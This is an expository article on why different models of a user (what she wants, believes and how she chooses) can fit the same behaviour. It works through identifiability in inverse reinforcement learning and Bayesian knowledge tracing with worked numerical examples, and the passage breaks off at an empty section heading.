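# Verifying a model of a user when many different models fit the same behaviour

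## What a user model is and what it takes to verify one

A user model is an account of what a person wants, believes and can do. Designers of recommendation systems, tutoring programs and AI assistants use these models to predict how people will behave and decide how to help them. Very different user models can predict the same behaviour, so a model may match everything a person has done and still be wrong about them.

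A woman opens a news app thirty times a day. She may enjoy following politics. She may be anxious and want to hear bad news early. Or she may open the app out of habit whenever she has a free minute. Interest, anxiety and habit could each explain the thirty openings, but they call for different help. An interested reader would like better articles. An anxious one might prefer a single alert that goes off only if what she fears happens, and someone who dislikes her habit might want the icon off her home screen. A wrong guess can leave her worse off, because more articles may make an anxious reader more anxious, and hiding the icon would annoy someone who likes the news.

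*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a party guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest actually hopes it will be moved away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right. Online platforms are in the host's position because they infer what people want largely from clicks, viewing time and other usage data.

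### The parts of a user model

Explanations like interest and habit are easier to compare in one notation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that infer preferences from behaviour, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both use much the same concepts. A *state* $s$ is the situation the user is in, such as standing at the bus stop, phone in hand, ten minutes after she last looked at it. An *action* $a$ is something she can do there. The *reward function* $r(s,a)$ gives a number for how much she values each action in each state. A *discount factor* $\beta$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later; at $\beta = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. Her *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that she takes action $a$ in state $s$, which unlimited observation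 would reveal.

Two more parts stand between the reward function and the policy. Her *internal model* $b(s' \mid s,a)$ is her own belief about which state will follow an action, and it may be wrong. The *planner* is the process, rational or not, that turns her reward function into a policy. The planner that researchers assume most often is the *softmax rule*, under which the probability of an action rises with the exponential of its value:

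$$\pi(a \mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}, \qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'} b(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total value she expects from an action, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value $V(s')$ of the states she thinks it leads to. The number $\sigma$ sets how noisy her choices are. With $\sigma = 1$ and two options whose values differ by 1, she takes the better one about 73 percent of the time, and this rises toward 100 percent as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

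Even this formula has two interpretations, which give the same choice probabilities. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists assume that the user always picks her best option but knows things about her options that the observer cannot see. Machine-learning researchers instead assume that she has a direct preference for randomizing her choices.

The three explanations for her use of the news app place the cause in different parts of the user model. Interest is part of the reward function. Anxiety belongs at least partly to the internal model, if she overestimates the chance that something terrible is happening. Habit belongs to the planner, because she acts on a cue without weighing the consequences.

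*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. It needs a planner, which describes how preferences produce behaviour, and nobody knows the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of this process would settle many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. Most IRL methods instead assume some simple form of noisy optimality. The difference between how the user chooses and how the method assumes she chooses is called *misspecification*, and Skalse and Abate expect that no realistic method will ever be free of it.

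### Why more data may not help

Someone who watches the news reader for three days will not know whether she averages 25 or 35 openings a day. Three more months of records would settle that, but they would not show why she opens the app. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separated these two kinds of ignorance by supposing that the observer already knows the exact probabilities of everything observable, and then asking what the observer still could not determine.

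Two user models are *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same behaviour, with the same probabilities, under the conditions observed. A quantity is *identifiable* if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of a stated kind would determine its value. This means that every model that satisfies the assumptions and is observationally equivalent to the true one must give the quantity the same value.

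Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true supply and demand equations of a market, blends them in two different proportions, and presents the blends as the originals. Any prices and quantities that satisfy the true equations also satisfy the fake ones, so as long as the fake curves slope the right way, no number of observations can expose them. An outside influence that directly affects only one side of the market can expose a fake. For example, if rainfall shifts supply but has no direct effect on demand, a fake demand equation with some supply blended in will contain rainfall, which the true one does not. The demand equation is then identifiable, provided both assumptions about rainfall are true.

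The model in Kleinberg and colleagues sets the same trap for anyone studying a news feed. After each item the reader still has an interest in going on with probability $q$. Separately, each item sets off, with probability $p$, an impulse to take the next one whether she wants it or not. She leaves once her interest has ended and no impulse holds her. Each item is worth $v$ on average while the interest lasts, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ to her elsewhere. If she visits at all, the expected number of items $T$ in a session and her expected net benefit $S$ are

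$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

With $v=4$ and $W=1$, an interest model of the reader ($q=0.8$, $p=0.5$) and an impulse model ($q=0.5$, $p=0.8$) both predict an average session of six items. They also predict the same probability for every session length, because swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves the distribution unchanged. Yet the reader gains 14 from a visit if the interest model is right and only 2 if the impulse model is. Even a billion logged session lengths would show only that the two parameters are 0.5 and 0.8, not which value belongs to which parameter.

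This is *partial identification*, where the data narrow the possibilities to a set (here, of two) but not to a single one. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, recommends reporting such sets instead of adding assumptions until only one answer remains, arguing that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions get stronger.

With no restrictions on the reward function, the set of reward functions that fit a user's behaviour is enormous. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the simplest example, a user who values everything equally, so that any action is optimal for her. Rawat and Rust give another example, for softmax users. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the user takes it, the softmax rule with $\sigma = 1$ returns her policy exactly, whatever that policy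 is. This reward function only restates her behaviour.

### Three jobs for a user model

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. It may be used to predict the user's behaviour while conditions stay the same, or to predict what she would do under conditions that differ from those observed, which is called *counterfactual prediction*. Sometimes it is used to state what she wants or believes, because someone intends to act on the answer.

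A model can do the first of these perfectly and fail at the others. Suppose the interest model and the impulse model have identical records until the news platform makes its feed slightly more gripping, which raises $p$ by 0.1. The interest model predicts that average sessions will grow from 6 items to 6.5 and that the reader will remain well served. The impulse model predicts that a visit will now leave her worse off and that she will stop coming.

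The log-probability reward function fails more completely. It gives every state a value of zero, so the modelled user does not care where her actions lead. If the app started delivering its news a week late, the model would still predict that she opens it thirty times a day.

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, raised this objection to the large economic forecasting models of his time. He accepted that they forecast well over short periods but argued that this was no evidence about their accuracy under a new policy. People fit their decision rules to their circumstances, so a policy that changes the circumstances changes the rules too. In his simplest example, if households spend according to the income they expect over the long run, they spend little of a one-off bonus and much more of a lasting raise. A forecaster who has seen mostly bonuses will predict spending from bonuses well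 but underestimate spending after a raise.

Rawat and Rust note that where conditions have changed often enough, a purely descriptive model can predict the effect of some further changes without knowledge of people's preferences. They contrast this with Denmark's tax on new cars, which had been very high for a long time and had varied little, so economists could not predict from past records what a cut would do. Instead, they estimated what car buyers want and simulated the market under other tax rates, so the accuracy of their predictions depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

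An assistant that acts for its user is closer to the Danish case than to the forecaster's. Muting alerts, summarising articles and reordering a feed all change the circumstances in which she chooses, so records from before she had the assistant show how she behaved under different conditions. Its designers need counterfactual prediction to know what a change will lead her to do, and they need to know what she wants in order to tell whether that would be an improvement. Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction: inferred preferences can be false if they help a system imitate someone, but they must be true if the system is built to understand that person.

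### Verification in four steps

Verifying a user model takes more than checking its fit. The first step is to state the assumptions about the user's planner and beliefs, and about which parts of the model will stay the same when conditions change. For the news feed, we assume that sessions follow the two-part process above and that $v$ and $W$ are known.

The second step is to list the models that remain equivalent under those assumptions. Here there are two, the interest model and the impulse model. In harder cases, establishing the list requires a proof, and an investigator who skips this step is likely to compare a favoured model with one or two weak alternatives.

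The next step is to find a case where the two models predict different results. Suppose the app pauses after every item for long enough that the impulse dies away and $p$ falls to zero. The interest model then predicts that average sessions will fall from six items to five, while the impulse model predicts a fall to two. Like rainfall in Koopmans's market, the pause changes one part of the system and leaves the rest as it was.

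The last step is to run the test, ideally by adding the pause to randomly chosen sessions. An average near five would count heavily against the impulse model, and an average near two would count heavily against the interest model. An average of three and a half would fit neither model well and would suggest that at least one of the listed assumptions is false. Perhaps the pause also bores her and shortens her interest.

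A model that passes the four steps has beaten the listed rivals under the stated assumptions, but not every conceivable rival. Friedman (1966), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, observes that if one hypothesis is consistent with the available evidence, infinitely many are, and that further evidence can rule out some of them but never leave only one. Gamboa (2023), in *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*, discusses claims that plants and bacteria think, and similarly concludes that a model's fit to behaviour is not, on its own, strong evidence that the mental process it describes is taking place. The four steps make a fit stronger evidence because at least one named rival would have failed to achieve it.

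Sometimes the third step fails because no feasible change in conditions distinguishes the rival models. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much the remaining ambiguity matters for different uses of an inferred reward function. If the same help is best under every remaining model of the news reader, there is no need to choose among them. If the best help differs, one can seek a different kind of evidence, such as by asking her, or choose help that works tolerably well whichever model is true.

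### When equivalent models are good enough

Many people who build predictive models would consider most of this unnecessary. On the *instrumentalist* view, a theory is a tool for prediction, and asking whether its inner parts are real adds nothing. Friedman holds that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is how well it predicts the class of phenomena it is meant to explain.

The instrumentalist seems right when the job is to predict behaviour under unchanged conditions. An engineer deciding how many servers the news app needs at eight in the morning can use the interest model, the impulse model or a table of last month's traffic. Any of them will do for this purpose, so effort spent telling equivalent models apart is wasted. Experience in economics gives the instrumentalist some further support. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, reviewed decades of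 attempts to recover stable preferences from data and called the record "at best, mixed", while looser descriptive models had stayed closer to the data.

The view is a weaker defence of a model that has only predicted behaviour under existing conditions. Friedman wants economics to predict the consequences of "any change in circumstances". By that standard, the interest and impulse models are competing theories, and one of them will fail when the feed changes.

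Verification is harder when two models predict the same behaviour under every condition anyone could arrange. A blog post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this case to a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish the angel theory from general relativity, so a physicist could use either one to make predictions. The post argues that preferences are different because an AI system may be built to satisfy them, and two sets of preferences that predict identical behaviour can lead the system to do very different things. Picking the simplest explanation does not help either, since the simplest account of human behaviour is that people are fully rational at all times.

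A commenter under the post gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee. She may want to drink that much, or she may wish she drank less but be unable to wake up without it. Both accounts can predict the same number of cups. A café can decide how much to brew without knowing which is true, but an assistant that shops for her needs to know. If she would make the same choices either way, the assistant has to rely on other evidence or on an assumption about how she chooses.

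## A worked case: three student models that predict the same average scores

Two user models can look equivalent just because someone compared them using a summary of the data. This happened with a popular model of how students learn. In 2007, two researchers presented three versions of it that predict the same average scores at every stage of practice but give very different estimates of how much the students know. Ten years later, two other researchers argued that one could distinguish the versions by using students' individual answers, and that the field had confused this supposed problem with a different, real one.

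### How knowledge tracing works

A tutoring program has to decide when a student has practised a skill enough. It records her answers, but these don't show directly what she knows, because she may guess right on a skill she lacks or make a careless mistake on one she has. *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in the 1990s, estimates her knowledge from her answers. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still one of the most widely used student models.

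The method handles each skill separately and assumes that a student either knows it or does not. It uses four probabilities:

- Prior knowledge, $K_0$, is the chance that she knows the skill before the first question.
- The learning rate, $T$, is the chance that one practice question teaches her the skill if she does not know it yet.
- The guess rate, $G$, is the chance that she answers correctly without knowing the skill.
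- The slip rate, $S$, is the chance that she answers wrongly although she knows it.

In the basic version, the student never forgets. The model doesn't represent what she wants, so it is simpler than the models of the news reader. $G$ and $S$ link what she knows to what she does.

The program keeps a running probability $k$ that she knows the skill, starting at $K_0$. After each answer it revises $k$ by Bayes' rule:

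$$k_{\text{right}}=\frac{k(1-S)}{k(1-S)+(1-k)G}, \qquad k_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{kS}{kS+(1-k)(1-G)}.$$

The program then allows for the chance $T$ that the question taught her the skill, which raises the revised value $k'$ to $k' + T(1-k')$. Once the result passes a threshold, typically 0.95, the program treats the skill as mastered and moves on.

### Why the average scores coincide

In *Identifiability*, Beck and Chang (2007) compared three sets of values for these parameters. In the first, which they call the knowledge model, students never guess right. The second, the guess model, has a guess rate of 0.30, the highest that the software for one well-known family of tutors allowed. The third resembles the settings of the Reading Tutor, a program that listens to children reading aloud. This model's guess rate is very high because the speech recogniser often accepts a word that the child has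 misread.

| | Knowledge model | Guess model | Reading Tutor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge $K_0$ | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Guess rate $G$ | 0 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Learning rate $T$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Slip rate $S$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Correct on question 1 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Correct on question 10 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Know the skill at question 10 | 83% | 75% | 62% |

Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, worked out why the scores agree. A student who lacks the skill has a chance $1-T$ of still lacking it after each question. The share of students who do not know the skill at question $t$ is therefore $(1-K_0)(1-T)^{t-1}$. If everyone knew it, a fraction $1-S$ of the answers would be correct. A student who lacks the skill answers correctly with probability $G$ instead, which is lower by $1-S-G$. The average score is then

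$$P(\text{correct at } t)=(1-S)-(1-K_0)(1-S-G)(1-T)^{t-1}.$$

Prior knowledge and guessing enter this formula only through the product $A=(1-K_0)(1-S-G)$. This product is $0.44 \times 0.95 = 0.418$ for the knowledge model, $0.64 \times 0.65 = 0.416$ for the guess model, and $0.99 \times 0.42 = 0.416$ for the Reading Tutor model. The first value differs because prior knowledge is rounded to 0.56, and using 0.562 would give 0.416.

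A class where nearly half the students lack the skill and never guess right earns the same average as a class where almost everyone lacks it and guesses right half the time. There is a continuous range of cases between these two, since $G$ can be raised a little and $K_0$ lowered to keep $A$ the same. We can work out $S$, $T$ and $A$ from average scores, but not the two factors of $A$, however many students we test.

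### What the order of the answers adds

The average scores leave out which student gave which answers, though the tutor has this on record. Suppose a student gets the first question right. Under the knowledge model, she must know the skill. Under the Reading Tutor model, her answer is very weak evidence that she does, because almost everyone who gets the question right has guessed. The two models should therefore give different predictions for her second answer.

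Take the guess model. She knows the skill and answers correctly with probability $0.36 \times 0.95 = 0.342$, and she guesses correctly without knowing it with probability $0.64 \times 0.30 = 0.192$. A right answer therefore raises the chance that she knows the skill from 36 percent to $0.342/0.534$, or 64 percent. The chance to learn from the question lifts this to $0.640 + 0.1 \times 0.360 = 0.676$. Her chance of a second right answer is

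$$0.676 \times 0.95 + 0.324 \times 0.30 = 0.74.$$

If her first answer was wrong, the same steps lower the chance that she knows the skill to 4 percent and then raise it to 13 percent, which gives her a 39 percent chance of getting the second question right. Under the knowledge model, that chance is 95 percent if her first answer was right and 15 percent if it was wrong. Under the Reading Tutor model, the figures are 58 and 57 percent, so the first answer is almost no help in predicting the second.

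For a class of 1,000 students, the predictions are as follows.

| Answers to the first two questions | Knowledge model | Guess model | Reading Tutor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 505 | 395 | 309 |
| Wrong, then right | 68 | 181 | 267 |

Each model predicts that about 575 students will get the second question right, but they differ on which students, by margins far too large to be due to chance in a class of this size. Re-examining the existing records is therefore enough to tell the models apart, whereas separating the two news feed models required a new experiment with a pause between items.

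### When to stop practising

Beck and Chang point out that people build student models to run tutoring systems, where a wrong estimate of knowledge has consequences. They report that students need 24 practice opportunities to master the skill under the knowledge model and 32 under the Reading Tutor model, where mastery means a greater than 95 percent chance of knowing the skill. The formula for the share of students who lack the skill gives slightly lower figures. That share first falls below 5 percent at question 22 under the knowledge model, 26 under the guess model and 30 under the Reading Tutor model. A cut-off of 96 percent would reproduce the published 24 and 32. The knowledge and Reading Tutor models differ by eight questions either way, but the formula's figures are the correct ones for a 95 percent threshold.

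Those are class averages. The choice of model makes an even bigger difference when a tutor follows each student's answers. If a student gets every question right from the start and the threshold is 0.95, the tutor would move on after one answer under the knowledge model, three under the guess model and eight under the Reading Tutor model. Moving on after one answer would leave her without the skill if she had guessed, while the Reading Tutor model would give her seven unnecessary questions if she already knew it, and perhaps do the same for hundreds of other skills.

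### Choosing among the models by prior belief

Beck and Chang concluded that even ten times more data would leave many sets of parameters that fit equally well. They therefore added what researchers already believe about learning. For each parameter they chose a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible each value is before anyone looks at the answers. A prior works like a set of imaginary earlier observations. The one for the prior-knowledge parameter was equivalent to nine cases of a child who knew the word and six of a child who did not, so the estimate for a word with little data stays near 0.6, while plentiful data can move it elsewhere. They based the priors on estimates from earlier experiments but adjusted them by judgement because some of those estimates were absurd. About a tenth of the words had learning rates that implied mastery after a single exposure, and another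 tenth had rates that implied children would never learn them.

They tried this on records from 360 children, mostly six to eight years old, who had used the Reading Tutor during one school year. They treated each of the 3,532 different words as a separate skill. They fitted the model to data from some of the children, once with priors and once without, and tested both versions on the others. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On the children used for fitting, both versions scored 0.653. On the other children, the version with priors scored 0.620 and the version without them 0.614, a small but statistically reliable gain.

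The two versions had almost the same predictive accuracy, but they implied very different rates of learning, which would matter a great deal to a child using the program. A child would need 16 encounters with the word "Rome" to master it according to the version with priors, and 5,306 according to the version without them. About a quarter of all words had learning rates this low without priors, and none did with them.

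The best evidence for the priors came from data other than the children's answers. Children should already know more of the common English words, so Beck and Chang compared the estimates of $K_0$ with a table of word frequencies that they had not used to fit the models. Frequency accounted for 16 percent of the variation in $K_0$ with priors and 1 percent without. Most of the variation remains unexplained, but a model with arbitrary parameters would probably fail this test.

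However, a prior cannot add information about the particular students. When two models fit equally well, the choice between them depends on what the researchers believed beforehand. If Beck and Chang's priors were applied to the average scores of the three models above, they would rule out the knowledge model, because they assign no probability to a guess rate of zero. They would favour the guess model over the Reading Tutor model by a factor of more than a hundred million, mainly because a prior knowledge of 0.01 is so far from 0.6. If the students were in fact beginners, researchers using these priors would choose the wrong model and be very confident in it.

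### The correction

Van de Sande, in a paper revised in 2017, traced the ambiguity to how researchers fit the model. Some choose the parameters that minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual scores. With many students, this amounts to fitting the average curve, which has only three parameters. The alternative is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the parameters that make the students' actual sequences of answers most probable. Right and wrong answers change the estimate of knowledge in different ways, and $G$ affects both changes, so no adjustment of $K_0$ can offset a change in $G$ for both.

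Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) make the point more generally in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*. They used an existing theorem about *hidden Markov models*, in which an unseen state changes step by step and produces visible signals, to show that Bayesian knowledge tracing is identifiable under mild conditions on its parameters. Beck and Chang's three models are observationally equivalent to someone who sees only average scores, but the sequences distinguish them.

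A short calculation shows how the sequences settle the matter. Write $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ for the average scores on the first three questions. The formula for the average curve gives

$$T=1-\frac{p_3-p_2}{p_2-p_1}, \qquad A=\frac{p_2-p_1}{T}, \qquad 1-S=p_1+A.$$

Only the split of $A$ remains. The probability that a student gets both of the first two questions right works out as

$$P(\text{right, right})=(1-S)^2-A(1-S)-A(1-T)\,G,$$

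in which everything except $G$ is now known or observed. In the guess model the average scores are 0.534, 0.5756 and 0.6130, which return $T=0.1$, $A=0.416$ and $S=0.05$. The share of students with two right answers is 0.395, and solving for $G$ gives 0.30. Prior knowledge then follows from $A$.

The calculation works only if some students lack the skill at the start, some but not all of them learn it at each step, and knowing the skill affects the answers. It also requires three answers per student. With only two, there are four possible sequences, whose probabilities must add up to one, so the data supply three independent numbers for four unknown parameters. Whether the parameters can be identified therefore depends on the number of answers per student as well as the number of students.

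Beck and Chang fitted their Reading Tutor models by maximum likelihood, which uses each child's sequence of answers, so the coincidence of average curves cannot explain the 5,306 encounters with "Rome", but scarce data might. The children read about 1.95 million words, or roughly one and a half readings per child for each of the 3,532 words, and common words made up much of that total. For many words, few children can have left a record long enough to be informative. Priors are a reasonable way to help with scarce data, even though the theoretical argument for them was wrong.

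Researchers still repeat the original claim despite its correction. In 2026 Pradhan and colleagues refer to well-known identifiability issues in Bayesian knowledge tracing and recommend priors to reduce them. Their software also offers a version in which students can forget, and this version does have an exact ambiguity. Swapping the labels "knows" and "does not know", exchanging learning with forgetting, and adjusting the other parameters to match produces a second model that predicts every sequence of answers equally well. For example, the guess model with a little forgetting becomes a model in which students who lack the skill answer correctly 95 percent of the time and those who have it only 30 percent. Assuming only that knowing a skill makes a right answer more likely rules out the swapped version.

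### Parameters that contradict their names

Doroudi and Brunskill argue that researchers had confused identifiability with another problem, which does arise in practice. They call it *semantic model degeneracy*, meaning that the best-fitting parameters are inconsistent with the ideas behind the model. For example, a slip rate is supposed to measure occasional careless mistakes by students who know a skill. If the best-fitting rate has those students getting it wrong almost half the time, it must be measuring something else.

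To show how this can happen, they generated data from other models of learning and fitted Bayesian knowledge tracing to the results. The fitted parameters could be degenerate even though the simulated students behaved quite sensibly. A later paper by the same two researchers, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, contains a similar test with detailed figures. Its simulated students learn gradually, according to a rule called the additive factor model. Each practice question raises the chance of a right answer by a small step:

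$$P(\text{correct at } i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta+\gamma i)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the student's starting ability and $\gamma$ is the learning rate, which was 0.05 for slow learners and 0.1 for fast ones. Starting ability varied among students around an average of $-2$. A fast learner of average starting ability would have a 13 percent chance of answering the first question correctly and a 50 percent chance on the twentieth, the last in the simulated records.

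Bayesian knowledge tracing cannot represent a student who half knows something. The fitting program matched scores that climb slowly to a middling level by treating that level as full knowledge and the remaining errors as slips. The fitted slip rate was 0.45 for slow learners, 0.44 for fast learners and 0.41 for a mixture of the two. When the researchers used these fitted models to decide when to stop practice, the models classed slow learners as having mastered the material when they were getting about 45 to 49 percent of questions right, and fast learners when they were getting about 56 to 60 percent right.

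More data of the same kind would not fix this. With enough students, the estimated slip rate would converge on a value near 0.45, because that value lets an all-or-nothing model best imitate gradual learning. The parameter is identifiable if the model is true, but the model is misspecified, so even a precise estimate would not describe the actual students. *Parameter recovery*, a common check in which researchers simulate students from the model and refit it, would miss the fault because the simulated students would learn in the all-or-nothing way.

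Another response is to forbid parameter values that make no sense. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, require that a right answer never lower the estimate of a student's knowledge and that a wrong one never raise it, even after allowing for what she may have learned from the question. They show that this holds only if guess and slip rates add up to no more than one and prior knowledge exceeds

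$$\frac{(1-G)\,T}{1-S-G}.$$

For the Reading Tutor model, this minimum is 0.11 and prior knowledge is 0.01. A wrong answer raises the estimate from 1 percent to 10 percent, so the rule excludes the model. But the rise is sensible for a beginner, who almost certainly lacked the skill before the question and had a one in ten chance of learning it from the feedback. The rule would exclude a model of any class of complete beginners who learn at this rate.

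The constraints also fail to rule out the faulty models they might be expected to catch. The models fitted to the slow and mixed groups of gradual learners satisfy all the constraints, despite slip rates above 0.4. They also satisfy a stricter rule, which Van de Sande attributes to other researchers, that caps guess and slip rates at one half.

Longer practice would expose them. The model fitted to fast learners has a slip rate of 0.435, so it predicts that scores will never rise above 57 percent. Under gradual learning, a fast learner of average ability would reach 88 percent by question 40. To collect the evidence needed to choose between the two accounts, a tutor would sometimes have to continue past the point of supposed mastery. The same difficulty can affect other named parameters. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, warn that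 "naming a parameter 'forgetting rate' does not make it one". Their study of real learning records belongs with the field evidence.

A model can also be wrong while all its parameters look reasonable. In another simulation, Doroudi and Brunskill mixed two groups that both learned in the all-or-nothing way but at different rates, 0.05 and 0.3. A single model fitted to the mixture had a guess rate of 0.21 and a slip rate of 0.20, both close to the true value of 0.2, and a plausible learning rate of 0.10. When they used this model to decide when to stop practice, 5.5 percent of the slow learners moved on without the skill, compared with 0.3 percent of the fast ones, and a teacher could not have detected this problem from the fitted parameters.

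## Proofs about what users want, when their way of choosing is known

Knowledge tracing leaves out what the student wants. Once a model includes wants, even a complete record of the user's choices leaves some ambiguity. To see how much, we can assume that only her reward function is unknown. She follows the softmax rule, we know her discount factor $\beta$ and noise level $\sigma$, and her beliefs about where each action leads are correct.

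We can set sampling error aside too. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a softmax user takes every available action some of the time. If she can also get from any state to any other, an observer who watches for long enough can learn her policy and where each action leads by counting her choices and their results. The remaining task is to infer the rewards from the policy.

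### What choices reveal

Taking logarithms of the softmax rule for two actions in the same state, and subtracting one from the other, gives

$$\sigma \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a)-Q(s,a').$$

If a reader presses one button 73 percent of the time and another 27 percent, the ratio is about 2.7 and its natural logarithm is about 1. With $\sigma=1$, the long-run values of the two buttons differ by about 1. The values themselves could be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100.

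The choices also don't determine when the reward arrives, because $Q$ is the sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of whatever follows. Suppose an app's home screen has two buttons, "news" and "video". Each opens its own page, and the session ends after that page. Let $\beta=0.9$ and $\sigma=1$, and compare two reward functions.

| Reward for | Button model | Page model |
|---|---|---|
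| Pressing "news" | 1 | −0.8 |
| Pressing "video" | 0 | 0 |
| Being on the news page | 0 | 2 |
| Being on the video page | 0 | 0 |

In the button model, the user enjoys pressing "news" itself, while in the page model she finds opening the news a small chore but enjoys reading it. The long-run value of pressing "news" is $1+0.9\times 0=1$ in the button model and $-0.8+0.9\times 2=1$ in the page model. Pressing "video" is worth 0 in both, so both predict that she presses "news" 73 percent of the time, and recording more visits would not help us tell them apart.

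Now suppose an update makes the "news" button open the video page, and the reader knows this. In the button model, pressing "news" is still worth 1, so that model still predicts 73 percent. In the page model, pressing it now has a penalty of 0.8 and no reward, so its prediction falls to 31 percent.

### Every reward function that fits

The page model is one of infinitely many alternatives to the button model. To construct them all, pick any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the rewards to

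$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\,E[h(s')]-h(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the action. The change works like a loan. The user receives an advance of $\beta E[h(s')]$ when she acts and repays $h(s')$ when she arrives. Discounted to the moment of choice, the repayment exactly offsets the advance, so no action becomes more or less attractive than another. The page model comes from the button model by setting $h=-2$ on the news page and 0 elsewhere. She pays 1.8 when she presses "news", which turns her reward of 1 into −0.8, and gets 2 back on the page.

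The proof takes a few lines. For a softmax user, the value of being in a state is $V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$. Suppose the new rewards lower this value by $h(s)$ in every state. Then the new long-run value of an action is

$$Q_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta E[h(s')]-h(s)+\beta E[V(s')-h(s')]=Q(s,a)-h(s).$$

Every action in state $s$ loses the same amount, $h(s)$, so the value of the state falls by $h(s)$, as we supposed. Because $\beta$ is below 1, these equations have only one solution, so the values we supposed are the correct ones. The differences in value between actions in each state stay the same, and so does the policy.

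No other reward functions fit. The softmax rule implies that $\sigma\log\pi(a \mid s)=r(s,a)+\beta E[V(s')]-V(s)$. If another reward function $\tilde r$, with state values $\tilde V$, produces the same policy, it satisfies the same equation. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives $\tilde r=r+\beta E[h(s')]-h(s)$ with $h=V-\tilde V$. Equivalently, Cao and colleagues state that for any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy.

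From this we can also work out how much is missing. An app with 50 screens and four buttons on each has 200 unknown rewards. The four probabilities on each screen must add up to one, so the policy gives only 150 independent numbers. That leaves 50 numbers undetermined, one for each screen.

Choosing $h=V$ makes the reward function $\sigma \log\pi(a \mid s)$, which is why the log-probability reward from the first section always fits. In the two-button app, this reward is −0.31 for "news", −1.31 for "video" and 0 for being on either page. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that softmax choice can account for any policy that gives every action some probability. So if the rewards are unrestricted, a perfect fit is no evidence that the user follows the softmax rule.

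Some researchers pick a similar reward function without meaning to. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods treat an action's probability as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This in effect assumes that the user is short-sighted.

### Ambiguity that does no harm

Some of this freedom is harmless. Setting $h=-10$ everywhere adds 1 to every reward when $\beta=0.9$, but the user has no reason to choose differently if she gets the extra point whatever she does. The units of reward are also arbitrary, since doubling every reward along with $\sigma$ doesn't change any of the probabilities.

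Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this *representational* ambiguity. They consider users who always choose optimally, and treat two reward functions as equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call the other kind *experimental* ambiguity. It occurs when reward functions fit the behaviour in the environments observed so far equally well but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, as with the button and page models.

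Whether an ambiguity does harm also depends on what the reward function is used for. Skalse and Abate sort all reward functions into classes, with two in the same class if the planner turns them into the same policy. No method that relies on this planner can tell such functions apart. The button and page models are in the same class, which doesn't matter for predicting presses under the present layout but is a serious problem for planning the update.

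Skalse and Abate work out the classes for three planners. The first is the softmax rule used here. The second also chooses noisily but values each action as if all later choices will be perfect. The third always chooses the best action, and we can infer much less from its choices about what the user wants. If an optimal reader always presses "news", we learn that "news" is worth at least as much to her as "video", but the gap could be 0.01 or 1,000. The softmax rule lets us infer the size of the gap because it assumes that worse mistakes are rarer.

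They also let the reward depend on where an action happens to lead, which adds another kind of ambiguity. Suppose that refreshing a feed brings up a good post half the time, and that the session then ends. A reader who gets a reward of 2 from a good post and 0 from a dull one behaves the same as a reader who gets 1 from refreshing, whatever turns up. If closing the app is worth 0, each refreshes 73 percent of the time. If good posts begin to appear 90 percent of the time, the reader who cares about the posts will refresh 86 percent of the time, while the other will stay at 73 percent.

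### What narrows the set

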